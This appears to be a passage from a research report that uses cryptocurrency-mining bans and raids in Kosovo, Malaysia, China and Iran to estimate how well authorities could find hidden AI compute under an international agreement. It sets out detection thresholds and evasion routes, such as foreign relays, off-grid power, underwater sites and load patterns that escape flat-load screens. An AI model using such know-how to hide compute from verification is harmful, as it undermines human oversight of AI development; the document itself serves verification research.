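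Kosovo's government repeatedly used emergency powers. ForkLog's *Kosovo extends ban on Bitcoin mining* reports that the government extended the ban for 60 days from 1 August 2022, with the option of adding another 30 to 180 days.

A permanent law followed in November 2024. Article 7 of the Assembly of the Republic of Kosovo's *Law No. 08/L-295 on Crypto-Assets* (2024) lets miners operate if they buy power on the liberalised market, where prices are not regulated, or generate their own from renewable sources. Miners who use any other power face the penalties for illegal electricity supply. Miners also need a licence, and the central bank keeps a public register of licence holders.

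Kosovo went from banning cryptocurrency mining to regulating where miners get their electricity. This makes inspection simpler, since inspectors can ask for a supply contract. It would be a poor model for limiting AI, because anyone with enough solar panels or a small hydroelectric dam could run whatever they liked.

### Malaysia's campaign against stolen power

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia, so police target electricity theft. Deputy home minister Shamsul Anuar told parliament in July 2026 that between 2022 and May 2026 the authorities had seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the main figures, and ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the full set.

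That is about 25 machines per raid and one arrest for every 120 machines. ChinaTechNews treats the second ratio as a sign that miners have little to fear. Arrests per raid are a better measure, because one arrest can end an operation with hundreds of rigs. By that measure the risk is still low, because police arrest roughly one person for every five raids, and that person may be a technician, as in Johor. Many raids probably find nobody to arrest, since miners often keep their machines in unoccupied houses.

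Many illegal mining sites are probably never even raided. The energy ministry counted about 14,000 of them over five years and linked them to losses of around $1.1 billion. The 3,049 raids equal just over a fifth of that number, and the 629 arrests less than a twentieth. The figures don't cover exactly the same period, and TNB may have disconnected many sites without calling the police. Few of the arrests seem to lead to trials, since the minister was answering a question about why prosecutions were so scarce.

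The losses average about $79,000 per site, which suggests that many sites ran for a long time. A site with 25 S19 Pros would use about 59,000 kWh a month, worth $5,900 at 10 US cents per kWh, so its operators would need more than a year to steal that much. A few huge thefts may have raised the average, but it suggests that the Johor group was unlucky to be caught after a month.

Malaysian police have sometimes crushed confiscated mining machines with a steamroller in front of reporters. This keeps the machines from being resold, but old rigs are cheap to replace.

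Mining also returns to places the police have already raided. In July 2026 police seized 62 rigs from two operations in Seri Iskandar, a town in Perak state, according to The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026). Four months later they seized another 48 there, according to Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*. The later mine may have belonged to different people, in which case the first raid didn't deter them from mining in the town.

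TNB detected 610 cases of mining-related theft in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. Better detection could explain part of the increase, but there is little sign in these numbers that raids have made mining with stolen power rare.

### Whether raids or power prices matter more

A miner who only cares about money will keep going as long as mining earns more than raids are likely to cost. Let G be the profit from a month of mining, q the chance of a raid in that month and L the loss from a raid, which is the cost of replacing the machines plus any fine. Mining pays if

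G > q × L

so it stops paying when the monthly chance of a raid reaches G / L.

Dragan's figures give a rough value for that chance. He said that an investment of €3,000 to €4,000 earned about €300 a month with free power. If the loss is €3,500, mining stops being profitable at a monthly chance of 300 / 3,500, or 8.6%. That is 66% over a year, so the police would have to find about two out of three mines every year. A fine of three times the machines' value, the maximum in Iran, would raise L to €14,000. The police would then need to find about 23% of mines each year, which is much more realistic but still a large share.

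G also falls when miners have to pay for electricity. Murati's figures imply that imported power cost 20 to 40 cents per kWh that winter. The machines from Leposavic each used about 1,100 kWh a month. If Dragan's €300 came from a machine like that, paying 20 cents per kWh would cut his profit to €80, and paying 40 cents would turn it into a loss.

A second Kosovo miner was much less sensitive to the price of electricity. This miner had 40 GPUs and made a monthly profit of around €2,400 after paying about €170 for power, according to Gadgets 360 (2022). Electricity was less than 7% of revenue, so the bill would have had to rise fifteenfold to eliminate the profit. The table assumes that each GPU drew 150 watts and that the equipment cost €28,000, in line with Dragan's ratio of investment to income.

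| Miner | Price of power per kWh | Monthly profit | Share of mines police must find each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One €3,500 machine | Free | €300 | 66% |
| One €3,500 machine | 20 cents | €80 | 24% |
| One €3,500 machine | 40 cents | Loss of €140 | None |
| 40 GPUs | 4 cents (actual bill) | €2,400 | 66% |
| 40 GPUs | 20 cents | €1,700 | 53% |
| 40 GPUs | 40 cents | €840 | 31% |

The price of power matters more to Dragan than any plausible number of raids. Even a power price of 40 cents would not have deterred the GPU miner without raids, though it would have halved the number of mines the police needed to find. Ethereum's switch to proof of stake that September probably hurt this miner most.

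These calculations use prices from a good period for miners. Mining revenue per unit of hash rate has since fallen to a record low, so the same number of raids would deter more people today. The calculations also leave out prison, which a miner with a family may fear far more than losing the machines. However, machines lose resale value as they age, so a miner loses less when older ones are seized.

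Iran's enforcement rate has probably been well below the 23% needed with the maximum fine. If about 700,000 illegal rigs are running there, as a Tavanir official estimated, seizing 7,000 a year removes 1% of them, and seizing 80,000 would remove only 11%. Dragan's rate of return may be a fair guide to Iran, since a miner who pays a tenth of the cost of power is nearly as well off as one who pays nothing.

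Higher electricity prices affect even miners whom nobody has found, but only if they pay for their power. Raising the tariff would not affect the Johor group or most of the miners caught in Tehran, and it might lead some paying customers to bypass their meters. Nor would it have affected miners in northern Kosovo while nobody there paid the bills. A government has to stop the theft before higher prices can have much effect, so it still needs meters, line balances and some raids.

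Higher electricity prices would barely affect an AI operator. An H100 that draws 1.2 kW uses about 10,500 kWh a year, which costs around $470 at the median price in the Cambridge survey. Even at ten times that price, a year's electricity would cost far less than the chip. Seizure would hurt more, since a server with eight H100s draws about as much power as three S19 Pros but costs many times as much to replace. The threat of seizure might deter a business, but it wouldn't deter an operator who wants a forbidden model badly enough to write off the hardware, so the authorities would have to find that operator.

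## Measuring how much mining a ban removes

Measuring how much mining a ban has stopped requires estimates of how much there was before the ban and how much continued in secret. Seizure totals count only the machines police have found. For China, researchers have used miners' internet addresses and provincial electricity statistics. In Kazakhstan and Iran, internet shutdowns cut off most miners at once, which gives a rough check on estimates of total mining there.

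### Counting miners by their internet addresses

The most widely used figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map of Bitcoin mining by country. The map's *Methodology* explains that a mining pool can see the internet address of every miner who connects to it. A few pools, which together have between 32% and 38% of the world's hash rate, add up their customers' hash rate by country and send Cambridge the totals without the addresses. The researchers combine the totals and assume that the rest of the world's miners are spread across countries in the same way.

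The method works only if the IP addresses show where the machines are and the partner pools' customers are typical of all miners. Most of the partner pools used to have their headquarters in China, so the map may overcount Chinese miners. Miners who connect through a VPN or a relay appear in the wrong place. At one pool, this made so much mining seem to come from Zhejiang province that Cambridge reassigned that mining to the other Chinese provinces in the pool's data.

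China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. The Block had reported the decline that April, as it notes in *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021). Comparing China's share today with the 75.5% of 2019 therefore overstates the ban's effect.

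The table shows what happened next. Cambridge publishes both the hash rate and the share of the world total for some countries, so dividing a country's hash rate by its share gives the world total.

| Month | China's share | World hash rate | China's hash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 34.3% | 120 EH/s | 41 EH/s |
| August 2021 | 0% | 121 EH/s | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 137 EH/s | 30.5 EH/s |
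| January 2022 | 21.1% | 188 EH/s | 39.6 EH/s |

China's share was also zero in July. Many people believed this figure at the time. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, wrote that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining in China. News reports still repeat the figure, including a Reuters story reprinted by LexisNexis as *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

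### Why the zero was probably false

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance came to doubt its own estimate that mining in China fell to zero after the ban. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that nobody could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines within a month. More likely, it suggests, many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign relays when the ban began. They would then have grown more confident and switched to relays inside China, which made them visible on Cambridge's map again.

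Miners have a reason to prefer a nearby relay, because a distant one delays their messages, so they sometimes finish a block just after somebody else has and earn nothing for it. Cambridge thinks this preference normally keeps the map fairly accurate, except after a sudden shock such as a ban. It cites Germany and Ireland as evidence that miners do disguise their location. The two countries had 3.06% and 1.97% of the world's hash rate on the map, but no known significant mines.

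CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives much the same explanation more bluntly. Most miners are businesses with warehouse leases and power contracts, so they could not all have left in July and come back in September. CoinDesk accepts that some of the more visible companies did move at least part of their operations abroad.

The world totals support this explanation. Between June and August, China's 41 EH/s disappeared from the map but the world total hardly changed. If the drop was real, miners in other countries would have had to add about 42 EH/s in two months, the equivalent of some 380,000 S19 Pros. In September, China gained 30.5 EH/s on the map while the world total grew by only 16 EH/s, so the rest of the world apparently lost 14.5 EH/s in a month when mining was growing in Kazakhstan. The simplest explanation is that at least 14.5 EH/s of the Chinese machines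 had been running under foreign addresses in August. If all 30.5 EH/s had been running that way, China's true share in August was about 25%.

Miners did shut down, however. A VPN cannot disguise the world's total hash rate, which anyone can estimate from how quickly new blocks appear. The total fell from a peak of more than 190 EH/s before the ban to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, a week after Sichuan cut off its miners. Blocks arrive at random, so a single day's figure can easily be off by a tenth, but miners outside China could have accounted for all 57 EH/s. Mining in China may really have been close to zero for a few days in late June, as miners switched off to see what the government would do. By August many of them were probably running again.

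The later figures could be wrong in either direction. By late 2021 most large pools were unreachable from Chinese addresses. This pushed miners towards foreign relays, which would make the 21% figure too low. The bias towards pools with Chinese roots would make it too high. One of the four partner pools, ViaBTC, also stopped reporting after November 2021, so the January figure comes from a slightly different sample.

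### What the electricity statistics show

George and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring electricity. They too describe mining as falling to zero in July and August 2021, but their main result does not depend on it. They use the Cambridge map only to identify the four provinces where most of the mining took place, and a relay is unlikely to hide that a whole province was important to mining.

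Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in these four provinces with the change in the rest of China over the same period. Suppose electricity use rises by 2% in the mining provinces after the ban and by 7% elsewhere. The method assumes electricity use in the mining provinces would also have risen by 7% without the ban, so it attributes the five-percentage-point gap to the ban. The comparison cancels out anything that affects the whole country equally, such as a national recession or a change in the price of Bitcoin.

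The study covers 31 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023 and adjusts for weather, season and each province's own growth trend. Electricity use in the two groups moved in parallel before the ban, which makes the comparison more believable. The result also holds after adjusting for COVID-19 lockdowns and for local economic activity, measured by the brightness of each province at night as seen from space.

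The study estimates that the ban cut electricity use in each mining province by 1,170 GWh a month, or about 5%. The total for the four provinces is 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of China's electricity use. A month has about 730 hours, so this is a constant load of 6.4 GW. The mining provinces burned less fossil fuel and sold more power to other provinces, and the study estimates that carbon emissions fell by 3.8 million tonnes a month.

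The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13.6 GW to a rise of 0.8 GW. A variant of the method gives more weight to the comparison provinces that best match the mining provinces' earlier growth. It estimates a fall of 5.7 GW, with an interval from almost zero to 11.3 GW.

The results for individual provinces are much more precise, but they do not match the map of mining very well.

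| Province | Change in monthly electricity use | Constant load |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 GWh | −3.9 GW |
| Yunnan | −1,738 GWh | −2.4 GW |
| Xinjiang | −444 GWh | −0.6 GW |
| Sichuan | +354 GWh (not significant) | +0.5 GW |

Xinjiang had more than a third of the world's hash rate in April 2020, but its electricity use barely fell. Inner Mongolia had only 8.1% but accounts for most of the total reduction. If it still had that share in early 2021, when the world total was about 150 EH/s, its miners were producing about 12 EH/s. Even if they had used only old S9 machines, they would have drawn about 1.2 GW, less than a third of the 3.9 GW that disappeared.

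GPUs mining other coins could explain some of the difference, since the Cambridge map covers only Bitcoin. Another likely cause is that the energy-saving campaign behind Inner Mongolia's mining ban also restricted heavy industry. George and colleagues adjust for a central government warning to nine provinces that were missing their energy targets, but Inner Mongolia was not among them. The 6.4 GW therefore probably includes some savings unrelated to mining.

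Sichuan has the opposite problem. The study suggests that miners there moved to off-grid dams and that the province enforced the ban weakly. Alternatively, something else may have raised Sichuan's electricity use by as much as the ban reduced it. Factories drawn by cheap new power could have done so, since two huge hydropower plants opened in Sichuan and Yunnan in June 2021.

### How many gigawatts stayed hidden

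The hash rate that Cambridge observed in China in September 2021 can be converted into power. Miners measure a machine's efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it needs for a trillion guesses. At 1 J/TH, a hash rate of 1 EH/s uses 1 MW.

Bitmain's specifications give a reasonable range for 2021. The S19 Pro, one of the best machines of the time, needs about 29.5 J/TH, and the S9 about 97. The 30.47 EH/s would therefore have used

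30.47 × 29.5 ≈ 900 MW if all the machines were S19 Pros

30.47 × 97 ≈ 3,000 MW if they were all S9s

The real fleet was a mixture, so the hidden load was probably near the middle, at perhaps 2 GW. Fans and cooling would add a little. By January 2022 China's hash rate had risen to 39.6 EH/s, which implies a load of 1.2 to 3.8 GW.

The share of China's mining that survived the ban can be estimated from power use or hash rate. If the ban removed 6.4 GW and left 0.9 to 3 GW, between 12% and 32% of the original load survived in September 2021. Comparing hash rates doesn't require a guess about the machines' efficiency, as long as hidden machines were about as efficient as the rest. China's 46% share in April 2021 was roughly 69 to 89 EH/s, depending on whether the world total was nearer its January average or its peak before the ban. The surviving 30.47 EH/s is 34 to 44% of that.

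The higher range is more believable. Even with the widest assumptions about efficiency, the drop from 69–89 EH/s to 30–40 EH/s would have cut power use by 0.9 to 5.7 GW, so Bitcoin mining alone does not easily explain a fall of 6.4 GW. On these figures, the ban stopped somewhat more than half of China's Bitcoin mining in its first four months. It could have stopped considerably more if the Cambridge sample overstates China's share, or less if many miners were still using foreign relays in September.

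That is a substantial success for a government worried about power shortages. But even the lowest estimate leaves 900 MW of mining running in secret, enough to power at least 750,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much mining China has now

Cambridge's published map ends in January 2022. The most detailed estimates since then come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Luxor knows the industry well because it runs a mining pool, trades rigs and sells software for them. But it may still miss miners who hide from the Chinese government.

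Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of the world's hash rate, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) put the previous quarter's share at 13.8%. ForkLog reports that the share fell to 11.7% in early 2026, after the December inspections in Xinjiang. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, by the third quarter. Only the United States and Russia had larger shares.

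Philpot reports in the second-quarter update that the December inspections took about 13% of China's capacity, or 19 EH/s, offline. This is close to the 20 EH/s that TheEnergyMag had inferred from the pools and far below the 100 EH/s in the first reports.

The table converts the estimates into power. For 2025 and 2026, the low figure uses 14 J/TH, the best efficiency Philpot gives for modern machines, and the high figure assumes S19 Pros.

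| Date | Hash rate in China | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 30.5 EH/s | 0.9 GW | 3.0 GW |
| January 2022 | 39.6 EH/s | 1.2 GW | 3.8 GW |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 145 EH/s | 2.0 GW | 4.3 GW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 115 EH/s | 1.6 GW | 3.4 GW |

China's miners now do nearly four times as much computing as they did in September 2021, but they may not use much more electricity, because their machines are more efficient. In that case, a ministry that tracks only the load on its grid would think mining had stayed about the same size. China's share of the world's mining has almost halved, because mining grew faster elsewhere. Whether the ban appears to be working therefore depends a great deal on whether it is judged by computing, electricity use or share of the world total.

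Officials in Xinjiang seem to have tolerated some of this mining, so not all of it is hidden. According to the Reuters story, miners are also taking advantage of a boom in data centre construction in energy-rich provinces. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) mentions a surplus of data centres, which would give miners buildings that already have power and cooling.

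Enforcement also explains only part of the recent decline. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and the global hash rate fell by 12% from its December peak as owners switched off older machines. Philpot attributes China's losses over the year to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but the United States lost 8% of its hash rate in one quarter without a ban. To isolate the effect of enforcement, a researcher would have to compare China with countries where miners had similar machines and power prices.

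National totals can be misleading, as in Venezuela, where the hash rate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in 2026 even though the government had reaffirmed a complete ban on mining that May. An author of a Luxor report on the country told Philpot that the state runs most of Venezuela's mining, on power that the grid can't use, while it cracks down on private miners who use household electricity. The rising total is therefore weak evidence of how well private miners are evading the ban.

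### Mining that moved abroad

China's ban also increased mining elsewhere. George and colleagues traced part of this shift through customs records. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to the six other main mining countries rose by 30% compared with exports of similar electronics. The increase was largest for the United States, at about $34 million a month. Within the United States, the equipment went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

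After miners left China, electricity use in the five main American mining states rose by an average of 416 GWh a month per state, or 2.4%. The increase was in commercial and industrial use, not household use, so the miners seem to have set up openly in large buildings, since they had no reason to hide. Much of the extra power came from old coal plants, which ran for nearly two hours longer each day.

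To work out the net effect, the researchers analysed both countries together. They found a fall of 1,692 GWh a month in each of the four Chinese provinces and a rise of 419 GWh in each of the five American states. The leakage, meaning the part of the saving that reappeared elsewhere, is

(5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692) = 31%

The same calculation for electricity from fossil fuels gives 37%.

These percentages depend on the choice of comparison. China's saving is 9.3 GW in the joint analysis but 6.4 GW when China is analyzed alone. Dividing the American increase by the smaller saving would give a leakage of 44%. The calculation also leaves out every other country. George and colleagues found little change in the other main mining countries as a group, but Kazakhstan's share on the Cambridge map rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August. Some of that rise may have come from Chinese miners using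 Kazakh relays.

Measured in computing power instead of electricity, the leakage was close to total. The global hash rate had nearly returned to its earlier peak by 21 December 2021, six months after the mines in Sichuan lost power, and it set a new record in February 2022. Machines moved out of China accounted for only part of this recovery. The closures also left a larger share of Bitcoin's nearly fixed reward to the remaining miners, which encouraged them to buy new machines. AI has no such fixed reward, but a shortage of computing in one country would still raise the price customers there would pay for it abroad.

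### GPUs that moved to other coins

No ban has matched the effect of Ethereum's switch to proof of stake in September 2022, which ended all mining of the coin worldwide at once, without inspections. Miners still had working GPUs, though, and could look for other uses for them.

George and colleagues compared the hash rates of other coins just before and after Ethereum's switch away from mining. The hash rates of coins that GPUs can mine jumped, in some cases by more than on almost any other day in their history, while the hash rate of Bitcoin, which needs ASICs, did not change. The increases add up to 245 TH/s. Ethereum's hash rate had been about 830 TH/s, so the researchers conclude that roughly 30% of the saving was lost almost immediately.

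They call this figure a rough approximation, because a guess in one coin's puzzle can take more work than a guess in another's. It also includes 60 TH/s for Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine mainly with ASICs built for those coins. The most reliable part is the 140 TH/s that went to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum with a very similar puzzle. That alone is 17% of Ethereum's former hash rate. But the calculation misses GPUs that owners later sold for gaming or other computing, so the final share of machines that stayed in use was probably higher.

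The study's estimate of how much electricity the switch saved is harder to believe. The researchers estimate that American electricity use immediately fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW, depending on how many days before and after the switch they include. Yet they write that Ethereum mining worldwide had used about as much energy as Paraguay or Ghana, and 6.8 GW is several times what either country uses. The switch came in mid-September, when Americans are turning off their air conditioning. The researchers adjusted for temperature, but even a small error in that adjustment would be large compared with the effect of mining.

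What happened to the ASICs and GPUs differed because the GPUs could do work other than mining. An ASIC owner in China could move the machine, hide it or sell it to a miner abroad. A GPU owner could also run another program in the same room, and an electricity meter might show no change. George and colleagues expect AI data centres to be harder to move than mines because more money goes into their cooling and fibre-optic cables, but they think AI chips will be easier to put to other uses.

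### What happened when Kazakhstan went offline

Miners can hide their location from a mining pool, but they can't mine for long without an internet connection. When a government shuts down the internet nationwide, nearly all the country's miners stop, including those the authorities never found. The resulting drop in the global hash rate shows how much mining the country had.

Kazakhstan's government shut down the internet in January 2022, during violent protests. Meyer and Murray (2022) reported in *Crypto miners face an unfriendly world* that, by independent estimates, the world's Bitcoin production fell by 12%. Cambridge's map gives Kazakhstan 13.2% of the world's hash rate that month, so the two methods agree well.

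Part of the agreement may be luck. About 144 blocks normally appear in a day, and random variation alone changes that number by around 8% from one day to the next. If the estimates were based on a single day's blocks, the true drop could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than 25%. Estimates based on pools' reported hash rates would be more precise. Cambridge's figure is also an average for a month in which Kazakhstan was offline for about a week, so the country's normal share was probably a little higher.

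The result suggests that the Cambridge method works reasonably well in a country where most miners have no reason to hide. It can't confirm the figures for China, which has not had a national internet shutdown since the ban.

### How much mining Iran has

An internet outage in Iran in June 2025, during the conflict with Israel, offered a way to estimate illegal mining. National electricity use fell by 2,400 MW, and Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal rigs going offline, according to Iran International. WANA reported that Beklou, the head of Tehran province's distribution company, later cited official statistics of about 427,000 active machines nationwide, less than half of Tavanir's count, using more than 1,400 MW.

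Dividing the power by the number of machines shows whether each claim is at least consistent with itself.

| Figure | Machines | Power | Power per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavanir, on the June 2025 outage | 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |
| Beklou, all of Iran | 427,000 | 1,400 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Beklou, machines seized in Tehran province | 1,465 | 3.36 MW | 2.3 kW |

Both national claims pass this check, since the power use they imply per machine falls within the 2 to 3.5 kW that Hadi Sefidmou, who heads an Iranian body that oversees mining, gives for newer machines. But the check proves little if Tavanir got its figure of 900,000 rigs by dividing 2,400 MW by a typical machine's consumption. Beklou's 3.3 kW is well above the 2.3 kW average for the machines his company seized. At that average, 427,000 machines would use about 980 MW.

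The bigger weakness is Tavanir's assumption that miners caused the whole drop. The internet outage happened during a war, when offices and factories may close and people may leave the cities. The 2,400 MW drop is about 3.4% of Iran's 70,000 MW peak demand, and a slightly cooler day could cut demand for air conditioning by that much. Better evidence would be a sudden drop within minutes of the connection failing, at night as well as by day, and an equally sudden rise when the connection returned. Tavanir presumably has such records, but the reported statement gives only the total.

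Hash rate estimates imply a much smaller industry. Philpot puts Iran at about 7 EH/s in mid-2025, less than 1% of the world total. Even if every machine had been an S9, 7 EH/s would have needed only about 680 MW. With 2,400 MW, Iran could have produced 25 EH/s using S9s, or 81 EH/s using S19 Pros, about 9% of the world total. Sanctions and the law both give Iranian miners strong reasons to disguise their location, so Luxor could be missing many of them. It would have to be missing at least two-thirds for Tavanir's figure to be right, unless many of the rigs were mining other coins.

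Cambridge's figures for Iran show how easily miners can disappear from such estimates. Iran's share of global Bitcoin mining was 4.6% in April 2021 and 3.1% that August, but only 0.12% in January 2022. A winter ban had begun a few days before January, but it would have stopped mainly licensed miners. The fall of more than 95% in five months therefore looks a lot like the false zero reported for China.

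Tavanir also has a motive to prefer a high number, because it has to explain the blackouts to the public, and illegal miners are a more convenient explanation than a lack of power plants or electricity sold at a tenth of its cost. This doesn't prove that the company exaggerated, but even by its own figures, at least 80% of the power deficit has other causes. Tavanir's Mohammad Allahdad said that miners use nearly 2,000 MW and account for up to 20% of the deficit.

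The evidence fits a total of around 1 GW for Iranian mining in mid-2025 better than 2.4 GW, though it can't rule out 0.5 GW or 2 GW. A government that doesn't know the total to within a factor of two can't tell how much mining its raids have removed. If Iran seizes only about 7,000 rigs a year, the effect is far too small to show up in the national statistics.

A much larger change came in 2026. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran's military and energy infrastructure in late February, Iran's estimated hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s and stayed there. Philpot attributes this to an unstable grid and emergency power cuts, which stop hidden rigs as well as known ones.

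## Searching for small AI sites with the same methods

Inspectors found miners through the electricity their rigs used, the heat and noise they gave off, and the traffic they sent to mining pools. AI chips also use electricity and get hot, but they don't need to connect to a mining pool. A foreign inspector would have a harder time finding small AI sites than the country's own power company would, because the inspector has much less information.

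### What shows from above

Governments that banned mining searched their own territory, so they could rely on meters and police. Under an international limit on AI, each country would also want to check on the others, preferably without having to ask. Satellites allow that, and Koopmanschap and Barten recommend them as a first filter for large sites.

Cooling equipment makes a data centre identifiable. Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity by counting its cooling units and the fans on each one. This requires sharp images, in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less. Free, blurrier images can show land clearing and roof construction.

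As the first section explained, cooling equipment begins to look unusual only at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Smaller sites have the same chillers or air conditioners as ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey of American commercial buildings in which 43% of buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW AI site needs only about a ninth of that floor space.

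The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 MW is thin. It comes from a single test of software by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Software that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

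Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than knowing where to look. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. Epoch AI adds that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Most of the other 17 million chips are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

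A government might go much further to hide a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could train AI on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. Heat would probably reveal such a site only in shallow or calm water, but satellites would have a good chance of spotting its construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects inspectors to have trouble finding data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A private operator with a hundred chips needs only an ordinary building to hide them.

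### What a power company would see

The table compares AI sites with mines of roughly the same size from earlier sections.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Customers with similar loads | A mine of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10–12 MW | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals | Ben's off-grid site in Sichuan, 12 MW |
| 1,000 | 1–1.2 MW | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | The mine in Tianjin, about 750 kW |
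| 100 | 100–120 kW | Millions of mid-sized businesses | The repair shed in Nusaybin, about 146 kW |
| 16 | 16–19 kW | A few small shops, or about 15 American homes | The average farm in Alborz, about 15 kW |

A power company looking for a 10 MW site would hardly need a clever test, because it has so few customers of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Ten teams each visiting one site per working day could check 1,325 of them in about six months. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which would take the same teams four to twelve years. That estimate excludes other businesses with a similar load.

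Satellite images and electricity records work well together because they tend to produce different errors. Electricity records can reveal suspicious power use in a building that looks like a warehouse, and satellite images can show that a suspicious load belongs to a smelter. The combination is weaker at 1 MW. A cold store, for example, would look suspicious in both because it has a steady load and rooftop chillers.

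These limits will also shift as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years. At that rate, a site that needs 10 MW and cooling towers today would in five years need only about 1 MW and chillers like a supermarket's to do the same computing. If an authority could still find only sites above 10 MW, each site it missed could hold about ten times as much computing as it could today.

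Screening for a flat load may also work less well on AI than on mining. A mining rig earns money at night just as it does during the day, but a model that answers people's questions gets fewer of them at night. Suppose 16 H100s draw 18 kW for twelve busy hours and 7 kW for the other twelve. The table compares them with two of the customers from the section on electricity data.

| | Daily use | Load factor | Coefficient of variation |
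|---|---|---|---|
| Home with three rigs | 263 kWh | 89% | 0.07 |
| 16 H100s serving daytime users | 300 kWh | 69% | 0.44 |
| Small shop | 144 kWh | 60% | 0.67 |

The AI site is more like the shop than the mine by both measures of flatness. It still uses twice as much electricity as the shop, so a screen based on total use would flag it, along with bakeries, restaurants and other customers that use 300 kWh a day.

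Some inference does not follow the working day. A model that writes software or does research on its own can run all night, and the owner of expensive chips has good reason to keep them in use. A hidden site might therefore have a flat load, but an authority that looked only for flat loads would miss sites whose load rises and falls with the working day.

### Why Iran finds sites that experts consider too small

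Scher and Thiergart judge that a site with 5,000 H100s uses too little electricity to be detected that way. They put its demand at about 6 MW, roughly that of 5,500 American homes. Yet the illegal mines that officials found in Tehran province averaged 32 kW, almost 200 times less.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require countries to find and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The smallest of these would draw 16 to 19 kW, which is between the averages for mines in Alborz and Tehran. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They call finding 16 "likely to be challenging", but Iran's power companies regularly find mines that draw about as much power.

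Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who is searching. Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check on each other. A foreign inspector can see power lines and substations in satellite images, but a 6 MW site doesn't need a conspicuous power line, and it could occupy part of an existing data centre. Governments also have power sources that utilities don't meter. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more. Tehran's power company, by contrast, has records for every customer and line in the province and can send someone to inspect a site.

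The advantage disappears if the government is hiding the site. In Fuzhou, a mine used a tenth of the city's electricity while the local party chief protected it. A foreign inspector who asked for that city's records would have depended on the party chief's subordinates.

Most of Tehran's miners were also easier to find because they stole electricity, but an AI operator has little reason to do so. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and would use about $7,500 of electricity a year at the median price in the Cambridge survey. An operator who pays the bill leaves no unexplained loss to investigate.

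The sites that officials found do not show how many they missed. Iran's running totals suggest that it seizes about 7,000 machines a year, which would be only 1 or 2% of the machines that officials believe are operating. Tehran's record shows that a power company can find a 32 kW site, but its chance of finding any particular one may be small.

An authority could estimate how many sites it has missed by comparing the results of two search methods. Suppose electricity data leads to 100 sites and tips lead to 50, with ten sites on both lists. The electricity search found ten of the 50 sites that tips revealed, or one in five. If it also found one in five of all sites, there are 500 in total, and the two methods together missed 360. The true number is probably higher, because large, noisy sites are likely to be on both lists and small, quiet ones on neither.

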